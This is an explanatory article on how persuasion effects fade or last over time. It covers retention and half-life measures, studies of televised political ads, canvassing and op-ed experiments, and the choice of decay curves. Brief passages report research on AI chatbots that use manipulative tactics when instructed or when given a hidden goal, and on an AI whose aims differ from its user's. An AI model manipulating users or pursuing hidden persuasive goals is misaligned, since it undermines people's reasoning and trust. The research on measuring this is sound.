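# Decay and delayed effects of persuasion over time

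## What it means for a persuasion effect to last

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Its effects vary in size and duration. An advertisement, a speech or a conversation with a chatbot can shift an opinion for an hour or for years. Suppose a voter hears an argument for a new local tax six weeks before voting on it. A researcher could ask for her opinion one minute later, one week later or on the day of the vote. Only her answer on the day of the vote can show whether the argument changed the result.

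Persuasion is much easier to measure a minute after the message than weeks later, and most experiments stop there. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (2017) describes the typical survey experiment as one in which participants give some background information, see a message and answer questions about it, all within a few minutes. Research on AI persuasion has mostly followed the same pattern. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments with chatbots and AI-written messages, notes that few followed up with participants later.

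### Effects, controls and half-lives

The persuasion effect at time t, written E(t), is the average attitude or belief of people who received a message minus the average in a comparable control group, with both groups measured at time t. E(0) is the effect right after the message. Researchers usually make the groups comparable by assigning people at random. They may also give the control group an activity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so that the effect of chatting itself would not count as persuasion.

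Suppose that people rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| | Before the argument | Right after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the argument | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| Control group | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| Difference, E(t) | 0 | 10 | 4 |

After six weeks, support among the people who heard the argument was 8 points above its starting point. Someone who followed only this group would conclude that four fifths of the original change had survived. But support in the control group also rose by 4 points, perhaps because a bridge closed and the tax would pay for the repairs, so only the other 4 points are due to the argument. Events can also hide an effect. If support had dropped to 51 among the listeners and 45 in the control group, the listeners would be almost back where they began, but the effect would still be 6 points.

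Repeated questions cause a subtler problem, because people may rate a claim differently just because they have seen it before. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in three countries on whether help with fact-checking, from a chatbot or in simpler forms, made people better at judging claims a week later. Comparing each group's change over the week with the control group's change showed no lasting benefit overall. An apparent benefit in the American sample disappeared once the analysis separated claims that participants were rating for the second time from claims that were new to them.

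Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains, E(t)/E(0). In the table it is 4/10, or 40%. Coppock measured retention in 18 experiments and found that about half of the average effect remained after ten days. He prefers this ratio to the common practice of saying that an effect "persists" only if the later estimate is statistically significant. One of his examples is a 2003 experiment by Druckman and Nelson, in which a way of framing a bill raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the estimate was 0.41. Only about half of the participants had come back, and with so few people the later estimate did not differ significantly from either zero or 0.71. Under the common practice, the effect would be said not to persist, although the data were also compatible with no decay.

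The ratio becomes very unstable when the immediate effect is close to zero. It also doesn't show how large the remaining effect is. A ratio of 40% could mean that 0.8 points remain of a 2-point effect, which is hardly worth a campaign's money, or that 8 points remain of a 20-point effect, which could decide an election.

Decay is a fall in the size of E(t) as time passes. If an effect decays at a constant rate, so that it loses the same fraction of what is left in every week, its half-life h is the time in which it falls by half, and

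E(t) = E(0) × (1/2)^(t/h).

An effect that falls from 10 points to 4 in six weeks has a half-life of about four and a half weeks. Two measurements are enough to compute that number, but they can't show whether the rate of decay is constant, and for AI persuasion it probably isn't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. At a constant rate, 40% after one month means about 1% after five months and 0.01% after ten. In the later experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a retention of 14%. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.4 points, is 3% of the immediate effect, which is more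 than a constant rate would predict. The two projects used different AI models and issues, so their figures can't be treated as points on a single decay curve. Still, most likely much of the effect fades early and the rest fades slowly. If so, a half-life calculated from a one-month follow-up (a later survey of the same participants) will underestimate how much of the effect remains after a year.

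### What an average retention conceals

The argument about the tax had a 10-point effect and 40% retention. If every listener moved by 10 points, this could mean that each has kept 4 points, or that 40% of them have kept the whole change and the other 60% have returned to where they were. E(t) is 4 points in both cases.

The same average effect can produce different votes. Suppose listeners all started at 45 and vote for the tax if their support is above 50. If everyone keeps 4 points, they all stand at 49 on voting day and the argument has changed no votes. If 40% of them keep the full 10 points and the rest keep none, that 40% stand at 55 and vote for the tax. If the listeners had started at 48 instead, keeping 4 points would put them all at 52 and change every vote, while the second pattern would change only 40% of the votes.

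Harm often has a threshold too. A patient left with a slight, unfounded doubt about a medicine will probably keep taking it, but one who still fully believes a false claim about it may stop. So the average effect could stay within a limit while a minority of people suffered serious and lasting harm that the average would not reveal.

In a more extreme example from Coppock, half of a sample has an effect of 1 at the first measurement and 0 at the second, and the other half has 0 and then 1. Average retention is 100%, although nobody who changed at first has stayed changed. Researchers cannot directly observe which pattern an experiment produced, because they cannot observe the same person both with and without the message.

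In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried to measure persistence closer to the level of the individual. Days after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, they had an AI argue with people who held conspiracy theories about it. About a month later, 872 participants answered questions about a different event, an attack on a church in Michigan. On average, the people who had argued with the AI were not measurably less conspiratorial about the attack than the control participants (0.46 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 3.30 lower to 2.37 higher). The team had also planned to test whether, among people with the same initial belief, those who moved furthest during the first session held weaker conspiracy beliefs at the follow-up. They measured this with a "persistence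 coefficient", which includes changes of mind from any source, even in the control group. Anything that influenced both the answer right after the conversation and the answer a month later would distort the coefficient, so the team treats it as suggestive rather than causal.

Loose wording can blur the distinction between how many people stay persuaded and how much of the average change remains. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* surveyed 2,588 people about climate change in five waves. Its abstract gives durability after eight weeks as "6%-8% of individuals remaining persuaded", which sounds like a share of people. If the figure is a ratio of averages, as retention figures usually are, it could equally mean that nearly everyone kept a small part of the change.

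### Belief, attitude, memory and behaviour

So far "opinion" has covered several things that can fade at different rates: a belief (the tax would cost the voter £40 a year), an attitude (she likes the tax, or the councillor behind it), a memory of the argument, and an action (she votes accordingly). She may forget who said what but keep the attitude it gave her, or remember every figure after she has stopped caring about the tax.

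A message can change people's beliefs while barely changing their attitudes. During the last two months of the 2020 US election, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, tested fact-checks of current false claims in eight experiments with 17,681 participants. People who saw a false claim and its fact-check believed the claim less than people who saw only the claim, by 10.5 points out of 100. Feelings towards the politicians and groups concerned moved by less than a quarter of a point. The team did not want to leave anyone misinformed, so at the end of the first session it showed the fact-checks to those who had seen only the false claims. To measure duration, it therefore compared people who had seen both the claim and the fact-check with people who had seen neither. Of the effect on belief in this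 second comparison, 66% remained after a week or more and 50% remained at a third survey, more than two weeks after the first. A retention figure for attitudes would mean little here because the initial effect was so close to zero.

Beliefs can weaken overnight as people forget the information behind them, even without new opposing evidence. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports experiments in which people received information about products either as a statistic summarising many reviews or as a story about a single review. According to a summary published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the 984 participants in the main experiment stated their beliefs immediately and again a day later. For comparison, they also judged one product without any information. The effect of the statistics on beliefs faded by 73% in that day, and the effect of the stories by 32%.

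Behaviour is even harder to infer from the other measures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition did not tend to produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, neither distinguishable from zero. If attitudes predict behaviour this poorly within a single session, a follow-up survey of attitudes is unlikely to predict what people will do months later.

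The consequences of an act can also last after the persuasion that led to it has faded. In the study of expert persuaders, an AI raised donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. The influence on behaviour had apparently gone, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, if the voter in the example posts her ballot on the evening she hears the argument, E(0) is the measurement that matters, because decay over the next six weeks does not affect the count.

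### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a message should change a person's belief about a fact. It combines the prior, which is the probability the person gives a claim before the evidence arrives, with the likelihood, which is how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The result is the posterior, the probability the person should give the claim afterwards.

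Suppose the voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the tax would pay for itself. She then reads a favourable report from an auditor who, she believes, would issue such a report 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. Out of 100 such cases, the claim is true in 30, and 24 of those bring a favourable report. It is false in 70, and 14 of those bring one. The claim is therefore true in 24 of the 38 cases with a favourable report, so her posterior is 24/38, or about 63%.

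The calculation does not depend on time. If the fact is fixed and no further evidence arrives, the rule still gives 63% after six weeks. This permanent update conflicts with the retention figures above. Fading and a weak reaction are separate departures from the rule, though they are easy to confuse. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a simulated listener who gives evidence only about 0.3 of its proper weight. With that listener's settings, the auditor's report would move the voter from 30% to about 39%. She would have reacted too little, but her belief would not fade afterward, because nothing in the model would make it drift back.

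Economists also use the rule to study senders who choose what to reveal, a setting they call Bayesian persuasion. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, apply it to an AI whose aims differ from its user's. The AI sees a string of ones and zeros. The human knows only how probable each string is and wants to guess the digits correctly, while the AI wants as many guesses of "one" as possible. Yachbes and Tardos proved that the human scores at most one and a half times what they could using the prior probabilities alone, even when the AI uses whichever of its best strategies is most useful to the human. The human guesses once, straight after the AI's signal, so the result doesn't cover how long a persuasion effect lasts.

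### Manipulation and guarantees

A manipulation guarantee is a stated bound on how far an AI system may shift people's beliefs or choices in a prohibited way, together with the conditions under which the bound holds. One of those conditions is the horizon, the period after an interaction, or over a series of interactions, that the guarantee covers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The boundary is hard to define, because a definition that requires intent needs a way to measure intent in a machine, and one that doesn't may cover too much (*Characterizing Manipulation from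 AI Systems*, 2023). Opinion scores can't distinguish the two, since a good reason and a trick can change a score in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested an AI model on 10,101 people, therefore define their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour as "persuasive efficacy", although they sometimes also call it "manipulative efficacy". In their conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, but there was no significant difference in how often people changed their beliefs. Most of the evidence on duration also concerns persuasion in general, and applying it to manipulation assumes that both fade at similar rates.

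## How fast the effects of political advertising decay

Much of what researchers know about how long persuasion lasts comes from political advertising in the United States, where campaigns spend heavily and pollsters interview voters every day. Older studies often added up all the ads run in the month or more before a survey, as Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) point out in *How Quickly We Forget*. Such a total gives an ad from four weeks ago the same weight as one from last night, so it can't show how fast the effect fades. Better estimates came from an experiment in Texas and from Hill and colleagues' day-by-day analysis of two election years.

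### The Texas experiment

In January 2006, researchers randomly chose where and when many of the ads for Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign would start. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. The experiment covered about $2 million of television and radio ads. In the main television ad, Perry talked about his pride in the state over pictures of landscapes, schools and doctors' offices, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

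Broadcast television reaches everyone in a media market, the area that receives the same local stations, so the team randomised whole markets rather than individual voters. In 18 of the 20 markets in the three-week campaign, the team randomly assigned the start date of the television and radio ads and the amount of television airtime Perry bought. Interviewers phoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked how they would vote, without mentioning the ads. On any given day, the team could compare voters in markets where the ads were running with voters in markets where they had not yet started.

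Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in weeks when the television ads aired, and about 6 points higher at the maximum volume. The following week, the effect of the same ads was −0.17 points, which is close to zero. It was also gone when interviewers surveyed voters again about a month after the television campaign, just before the March primary. Radio ads had no significant effect. J-PAL puts the cost of maximum television advertising at about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter it won over, but little of that gain might remain a week or two later.

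J-PAL gives no margin of error for these estimates. The margin is probably wide, because precision depends more on the number of markets than on the number of interviews. People in the same market get the ads at the same time and are exposed to the same local events. With 18 randomised markets, an estimate of −0.17 is compatible with complete decay, and probably also with a remaining effect of about a point.

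### Two elections, day by day

Hill and colleagues combined existing surveys with records of the ads that had aired in each market, rather than running an experiment. For the 2000 presidential race between George W. Bush and Al Gore, they used about 12,000 telephone interviews from 1 September to Election Day. For the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives, they used an online survey of 3,002 people in nine Midwestern media markets. Different people answered each day, so they compared people who gave their opinions at different intervals after the ads instead of following the same people over time.

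For each respondent, they calculated one candidate's advertising lead over the other in the respondent's market on each day from the interview back to 42 days before it. They measured advertising volume in viewings, the number of times an average household would be expected to see an ad. Then they estimated how strongly each day's lead was related to the respondent's preference. The effect decays quickly if this relationship is strong for the most recent days but very weak for days a month earlier.

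The effect of advertising is hard to separate from other things that change votes, because a campaign that buys airtime in a close state also sends canvassers there. The team adjusted for party loyalty, personal characteristics, the county's past vote, stable differences between markets and each week's news. In the presidential data, it also allowed each market its own shift in the last two weeks, when canvassing peaks. Weekend pauses in advertising helped because they made the amount of advertising vary within a single market.

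As a check, Hill and colleagues looked at 864 respondents who never watched television news and probably watched little television of any kind, so they would have seen few of the ads. They found no significant effect of the ads in this group, but the group was too small to rule out an effect as strong as the one on people who did watch television news. On the scale of their statistical model, the estimated effect of same-day ads was 0.029 for those who never watched the news, with a standard error of 0.128, and 0.120 for those who did.

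In the presidential race, an ad seen on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect per viewing as an ad from the previous six weeks. Most of the effect disappeared within a few days, and then the decline slowed. Hill and colleagues estimate that the half-life was about four days and that 5% to 10% of an ad's initial impact remained after 42 days. In the 2006 races, the half-life was only one or two days, and they found essentially no effect after five days. The half-life was about three days in the 2012 presidential election, but that estimate is less precise and comes from a smaller sample.

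Even a small remainder can add up when ads run for weeks. Hill and colleagues simulated a race in which households see two ads a day for one candidate and one a day for the other:

| Increase in the chance of voting for the candidate with more ads | Presidential race, 2000 | State and House races, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| From ads in the last week | 1.89 points | 4.94 points |
| From ads in the five weeks before that | 2.05 points | 0.03 points |

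The evidence for a lasting effect in the presidential race is the estimate of 2.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval (0.04 to 3.23 points) that only just excludes zero. The evidence for rapid early decay is much stronger than the evidence that some of the effect lasted six weeks.

The 2006 results and the Texas experiment may well reflect the same decay, even though the Texas team found no effect in the week after the advertising. For a week of advertising like Perry's, Hill and colleagues' model predicts an effect of about 8 points on the seventh day, about half of which would remain on the eighth. The Texas figure is an average over the whole following week. If 8 points halve every day, that average is only a little over one point, which an experiment with 18 markets could easily miss.

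To check whether people vote on such short-lived opinions, Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with votes from about 3,000 counties in the 2000 election. Ads on the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as ads from the previous six weeks, much like the pattern in the surveys. Many voters apparently acted on opinions they would have lost a few days later.

A late advantage can therefore decide a close race. In one Ohio district in 2006, the Republican Deborah Pryce had a large advertising lead in the last week. Hill and colleagues estimate that this lead was worth 2.23 points, with a standard error of 1.13, and she won by less than one point. They contrast her with Meg Whitman, who spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, mostly on summer advertising, while her opponent spent $25 million. Whitman led until mid-September but lost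 clearly in November. Her defeat fits their advice that candidates in such races should save limited funds for the end, though it could have had many other causes.

### Why the effects were larger and shorter in smaller races

In the simulation, a two-to-one advertising lead on the day of the interview had an effect of about 2.5 points in the 2006 races and 0.5 in the presidential race. Hill and colleagues found that the effects of ads that made a stronger impression faded sooner.

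They explain this by how people form opinions. A voter who follows a race closely may judge each message as it arrives and remember her updated opinion even after forgetting the message. A voter who cares less may have no opinion stored, so when a pollster calls, she forms one from whatever she recalls easily, such as last night's ad. The ad can change her answer a great deal, but only for as long as she remembers it. If fewer people care about a House race than about the presidency, more voters will form their answers this way in the House race, and its ads will have larger but briefer effects.

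The presidential data contain a similar pattern by education. Ads had large but brief effects on the least educated voters, smaller, longer-lasting effects on the middle group, and very little effect on the most educated. Gerber and colleagues also think the Texas ads temporarily brought certain thoughts to mind without changing voters' stored judgments.

This explanation is plausible, but neither team observed what voters remembered, and Hill and colleagues say it needs more field research. They also admit few candidates in the 2006 races advertised heavily in the early weeks, so their data could have missed a lasting effect. The evidence is stronger for faster decay in the first days than for the claim that no effect remained.

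### Issue ads and later field studies

Texas voters already knew Perry, and each survey question was about choosing between candidates. Ads about a policy might work differently. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2022), a randomised experiment with television ads from interest groups. They assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of ads about either immigration or protecting transgender people from discrimination. They also randomly assigned each voter to receive a seemingly unrelated survey while the ads were still running, one day after they stopped or three days after.

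Voters remembered seeing the ads, but three of the four ads hardly changed their opinions. The fourth did, but its effect disappeared within a day. Voters also remembered a fact from one of the ads, so people can retain information from an ad without a lasting change of opinion. Because Kalla and Broockman randomised the date of the survey, they could measure decay over days, which was not possible with the weekly figures from Texas.

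A later experiment in Texas, during the 2014 race for governor, had a different result. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* (Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn, 2018) found that a campaign combining several kinds of outreach had some durable effects on attitudes towards the candidate, and smaller effects on turnout. Television was the most effective medium, but radio and internet ads also had noticeable effects. Shaw had also worked on the 2006 experiment. The result is consistent with the rapid decay of television ads in 2006, because voters who hear from a campaign in several ways may react differently from those who only see its television ads.

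Several recent field experiments found no initial effect that could decay. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no detectable effect on opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or turnout. Most of the presidential ads had gone to the party's own supporters, whose views the ads could do little to change. Thad Kousser and colleagues tested a public information campaign about election security among conservative voters in Texas in 2024. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the campaign did not raise general confidence in elections, although similar messages had had large effects in survey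 experiments.

Longer exposure can have larger effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US campaign in which people saw roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. Their party preferences shifted more than they do with most well-studied campaign methods. Because exposure was continuous, the experiment does not measure how fast the effect decays.

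Survey experiments with news stories suggest slower decay than the field experiments with ads. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had people read an article for or against legalising marijuana, or an unrelated one about grocery shopping. A week later, the participants used to measure duration could choose which article to read next, much as they would in ordinary life. Two more experiments used articles and video clips about breaking up large technology companies. They conclude that the effect of a single short article or clip can last for up to a week, although the evidence was stronger for some effects than for others. This is consistent with Coppock's finding that, on average, about half of the effect remains after ten days.

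Part of this difference may be due to attention. A survey participant is paid to read the article, or at least has to get past it, while a television viewer may be out of the room when an ad runs. Election ads also run among many other ads, including the opponent's, but few people hear arguments about breaking up technology companies every day.

### Forgetting and replies

Suppose ads raise a candidate's support by 5 points, and a week later the effect is 2 points. E(t) is the same whether voters have forgotten most of what they saw, or they remember all of it and the rival has won back 3 points by answering the ads.

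Randomising where ads run doesn't separate forgetting from the effect of a rival's replies, because a rival who answers the ads will do so mainly where they ran. The ads caused those replies, so their influence is correctly included in the ads' estimated effect. The estimate describes what a campaign can expect against that opponent in that race, but not how fast voters would forget the ads if nobody replied.

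Staggered launches also make decay harder to measure. Once the ads start in the later markets, the gap between early and late markets can close even if the effect on voters in the early ones hasn't faded. Researchers then have to use a statistical model to separate the effects of this week's ads from those of last week's, and their estimates depend partly on that model.

Hill and colleagues could separate some replies from forgetting because their records included both candidates' television ads. They could account for Gore's televised answers to Bush's ads, but not for leaflets, speeches or critical news reports. Later events can also make an effect seem to last longer than it would on its own. Hill and colleagues mention an earlier study by Shaw in which the effects of presidential debates lasted throughout a ten-day window. Journalists spend those days discussing who won, so the coverage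 may have kept renewing an effect that would otherwise have faded.

A campaign without an opponent would help separate the two explanations, and a German court ruling once led to something close to that. In 2007 a right-wing conservative party missed the 5% threshold for entering a state parliament by a single vote. The constitutional court ordered a new vote in one precinct because of possible election fraud. After a one-sided campaign about law and order, the party's share there rose more than sixfold. Jäger (2020), in *When Do Campaign Effects Persist for Years?*, compared the precinct with its immediate surroundings and found effects on voting that lasted nearly a decade.

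This fits the idea that persuasion lasts longer when nobody counters it. But the evidence comes from a single precinct, where residents saw ads and many also voted for the party in an election that had suddenly made their neighbourhood important. That experience may have attached them to the party more than any message could.

### Decay curves and forecasts

Most studies measure effects for only days or weeks. Estimating what remains after a year therefore requires extending a decay curve beyond the data, and the choice of curve can affect the estimate more than the data do.

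The exponential curve from the previous section, E(t) = E(0) × (1/2)^(t/h), ends up very close to zero. A variant of it has a lasting remainder R:

E(t) = R + (E(0) − R) × (1/2)^(t/h).

Here only the part above R fades. The curve would fit an audience in which some people change their minds for good and the others gradually return to their old opinions.

A power law declines quickly at first and then more and more slowly. With t in days,

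E(t) = E(0) × (1 + t)^(−d),

where a larger d means faster decay. Each doubling of 1 + t removes the same fraction. The curve therefore loses as large a share between days 1 and 3 as it does between days 49 and 99.

Hill and colleagues also tried a Weibull curve, E(t) = E(0) × e^(−d√t). It too falls steeply and then flattens, but it eventually drops faster than a power law. They took these curves from psychological research on how people forget facts and words, because they knew of no comparable study of persuasion.

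The invented argument for a local tax had an effect of 10 points immediately and 4 points after six weeks. Every curve in the following table passes through those two measurements.

| Curve | One week | Six weeks | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.003 |
| Exponential, remainder of 1 point | 8.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Exponential, remainder of 3 points | 8.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
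| Weibull | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Power law | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

After a year, the power law predicts an effect almost 700 times as large as the exponential curve does. The curve with a remainder has three unknowns, which two measurements can't determine. Any remainder from zero to just under 4 points fits both measurements perfectly, so the one-year forecast can be almost anything in that range.

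The forecast from this form of the power law depends on the unit of time. If t is in weeks instead of days, the curve still passes through both measurements, but the forecast for one year drops from 2.4 points to 1.5, because the "1" in the formula now stands for a week instead of a day. The two measurements don't determine which unit is right.

Even with about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 campaign, Hill and colleagues' estimates of the half-life ranged from 2 days with the power law to 11 days with the exponential curve. The Weibull curve fitted best, but the data were less than four times as probable under it as under the exponential curve, and only about 1.2 times as probable as under the power law. If the fitted curves are extended to a year, 2.6% of an ad's initial impact remains under the power law and 0.008% under the Weibull curve. Neither figure is a finding about ads after a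 year, since the data end at six weeks.

Measurements at well-chosen times could rule out some of these curves. In the table, the exponential curves are still above 8 points after one week, so a survey then would distinguish them from the power law. A survey after 90 days would distinguish a curve that levels off at 3 points from exponential decay to zero. But a typical experiment couldn't distinguish the curve that levels off from the power law at 90 days, when they are at 3.1 and 3.3 points. Only a much later survey could show whether the effect had stopped falling.

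Researchers can measure decay at more points in time if they randomise the delay before the follow-up, as Kalla and Broockman did. Giving people different delays also avoids repeatedly asking the same person about the same claim. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports two experiments on fact-checks, with 6,983 participants in total, and the second experiment randomised the delay. Overall, the effects of the fact-checks largely faded within two weeks.

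Combining studies can introduce a further error. A common method plots each study's later effect against its immediate effect and uses the slope to measure persistence. Suppose that, by chance, one study's treatment group had more people who already agreed with the ad than its control group. Its immediate effect will look too large, and so will its later effect if the same people return. In another study, chance may make both effects look too small. These shared errors make the immediate and later estimates rise and fall together across studies, even where little of the true effect has lasted. *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, the standard method therefore overestimates persistence, and proposes a correction.

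## Why some changes of mind fade and others last

A persuasion effect can shrink even if people remember the argument and hear no replies from the other side. People who heard the argument for the local tax may still know it but no longer think of it when someone mentions the tax. Or they may have drifted back to the view of taxes that they or their party have long held. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart if their survey only asks people to rate their support.

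### Four causes of decay

| Cause | What a researcher would observe |
|---|---|
| People forget the argument | Few listeners can recall it, and the effect stays small even if they think about the tax before rating it |
| The argument stops coming to mind | The effect grows again if people think about the tax before rating it |
| Opposing messages arrive | The effect shrinks among people who get an opposing message, and lasts among people who don't |
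| People return to a stable outlook | The effect shrinks most among people whose outlook conflicts with the argument, even if they remember it |

The cause matters to a campaign because a one-line reminder could restore the effect if listeners still know the argument, but would be useless if they had forgotten it. To find the cause, researchers could have a random half of each group write down everything they know about the tax before rating it. Comparing listeners who remember the argument with those who don't would be less informative, since those who remember it were probably more interested in the tax from the start.

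Opposing messages cause decay only if they shift the listeners' views more than the control group's. That could happen if a leaflet rebuts the argument the listeners heard, because the control group never heard the argument and so was not persuaded by it.

Researchers cannot easily tell when people are returning to a stable outlook, because everyone has some earlier opinion to return to. Party loyalty is easier to test than a purely personal outlook because researchers know in advance which way it should move people's opinions.

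### Opinion pieces

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested real newspaper opinion pieces on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant in the treatment groups read one of five articles arguing for a libertarian position, such as a flat income tax or vouchers for private health insurance in place of government-run health care for veterans. The control group read none. Everyone answered the same policy questions right afterwards, and the researchers invited them back after 10 and 30 days without showing them the articles again.

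The immediate effects on each article's main question ranged from 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, for an article on climate change, to 0.92 points, for a defence of Wall Street. The average over all the questions was 0.52 standard deviations among 3,571 participants, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it had hardly shrunk further by day 30. If it had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have remained by then. Coppock told the Yale Alumni Magazine that this persistence was "very weird".

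Coppock and colleagues suggest that the articles had an immediate effect partly because they brought certain considerations to mind, which would fade within ten days, and partly because they gave readers information, which would have a lasting effect. The curve also fits a simpler explanation, that half of the readers forgot the article within days and the other half remembered it for a month. Because the team used the articles exactly as the newspapers had printed them, the experiment can't show which feature of an article produced the lasting effect.

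The results count against party loyalty as the main cause of the decay. On the main questions, the articles initially moved Republicans by 0.88 points and Democrats by 0.58. If readers had then drifted back to their party's position, Democrats should have lost more of the effect, but it decayed similarly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Readers could still have been returning to their own earlier opinions, which would produce similar decay in every party.

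### Conversations on the doorstep

Political canvassers, who visit or phone voters, rarely change opinions for long. An experiment in Miami was an exception. Canvassers went door to door and talked with 501 voters about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, the canvasser asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to compare it with what transgender people experience. Voters answered seemingly unrelated surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. Those who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale than those who had talked about recycling, and they were still more accepting after three months.

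Support for a law against discrimination did not differ between the groups after three days or three weeks. At six weeks the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and the voters who had talked about transgender people were 0.36 points more supportive than the control group on a seven-point scale. This difference probably appeared because the definition led many voters in the control group to connect the law with people they disliked, not because support had grown among the voters who had the conversations. A survey can miss an effect if its question doesn't bring the relevant attitude to mind.

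The researchers then showed everyone an attack ad from a campaign against similar laws. Support fell in both groups, but the difference between them was still 0.40 points. By three months the ad's effect had disappeared, as the effects of most political ads do, while the effect of the conversation was 0.30 points. Neither three-month estimate would pass a conventional two-sided significance test, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

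Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tried to find out which part of such conversations matters. In the autumn of 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to 2,374 voters about unauthorised immigrants or, in the control group, briefly about something else. In the full version, canvassers listened to voters' views without judging them and told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They also asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. Then the canvassers corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments. A shorter version left out only the exchange of stories.

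The full version raised support for policies that help immigrants by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after about four and a half months. Voters strongly supported 33% of these policies, compared with 29% in the control group. The shorter version had no detectable effect. These estimates include voters who answered the door but ended the conversation early. Among those who began talking about the issue, the average effect on all the attitudes measured was about 0.12 standard deviations.

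Two further experiments about transgender people, one on doorsteps and the other by phone, followed voters for a month. Each had an effect that lasted until the final survey. In both, the effect was similar on questions asked after an opposing ad.

These experiments first surveyed people three days to a week after the conversation, so nobody can calculate how much of the initial effect lasted. If Coppock and colleagues had first surveyed their readers on day ten, they would have reported an effect that hardly faded. The doorstep conversations may have followed the same curve, with a rapid loss before the first survey.

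A lasting effect can also be small. After a month, the opinion pieces still had an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly four times as large as the effect of the immigration conversations on policy views. The comparison is rough, because Coppock and colleagues paid people to read about subjects such as railway funding, while the canvassers showed up unannounced to discuss one of the most bitterly contested issues in that year's election.

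### Careful thought

The best-known theory of why some persuasion lasts is the elaboration likelihood model, which grew out of an attempt to answer that question. "Elaboration" means careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes to attitude change. On the central route, people examine the arguments and are persuaded because they find them good. On the peripheral route, they respond to a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive speaker, without examining the arguments.

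Which route people take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think about the message. A homeowner who would pay the local tax may check the figures in a speech about it, while a visitor may judge the same speech by how competent the speaker sounds. Someone who is distracted or can't follow the figures will also rely on such cues. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, so most people use some of both.

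According to the model, attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about arguments last longer, resist opposing messages better and predict behaviour better than changes that come mostly from cues. The proposed reason is that thinking ties new information to what a person already knows about the subject. The homeowner has linked the tax to her income, the state of the bridge and last year's council budget, and any of these can remind her of her reasons, while the visitor has only an impression of a speaker.

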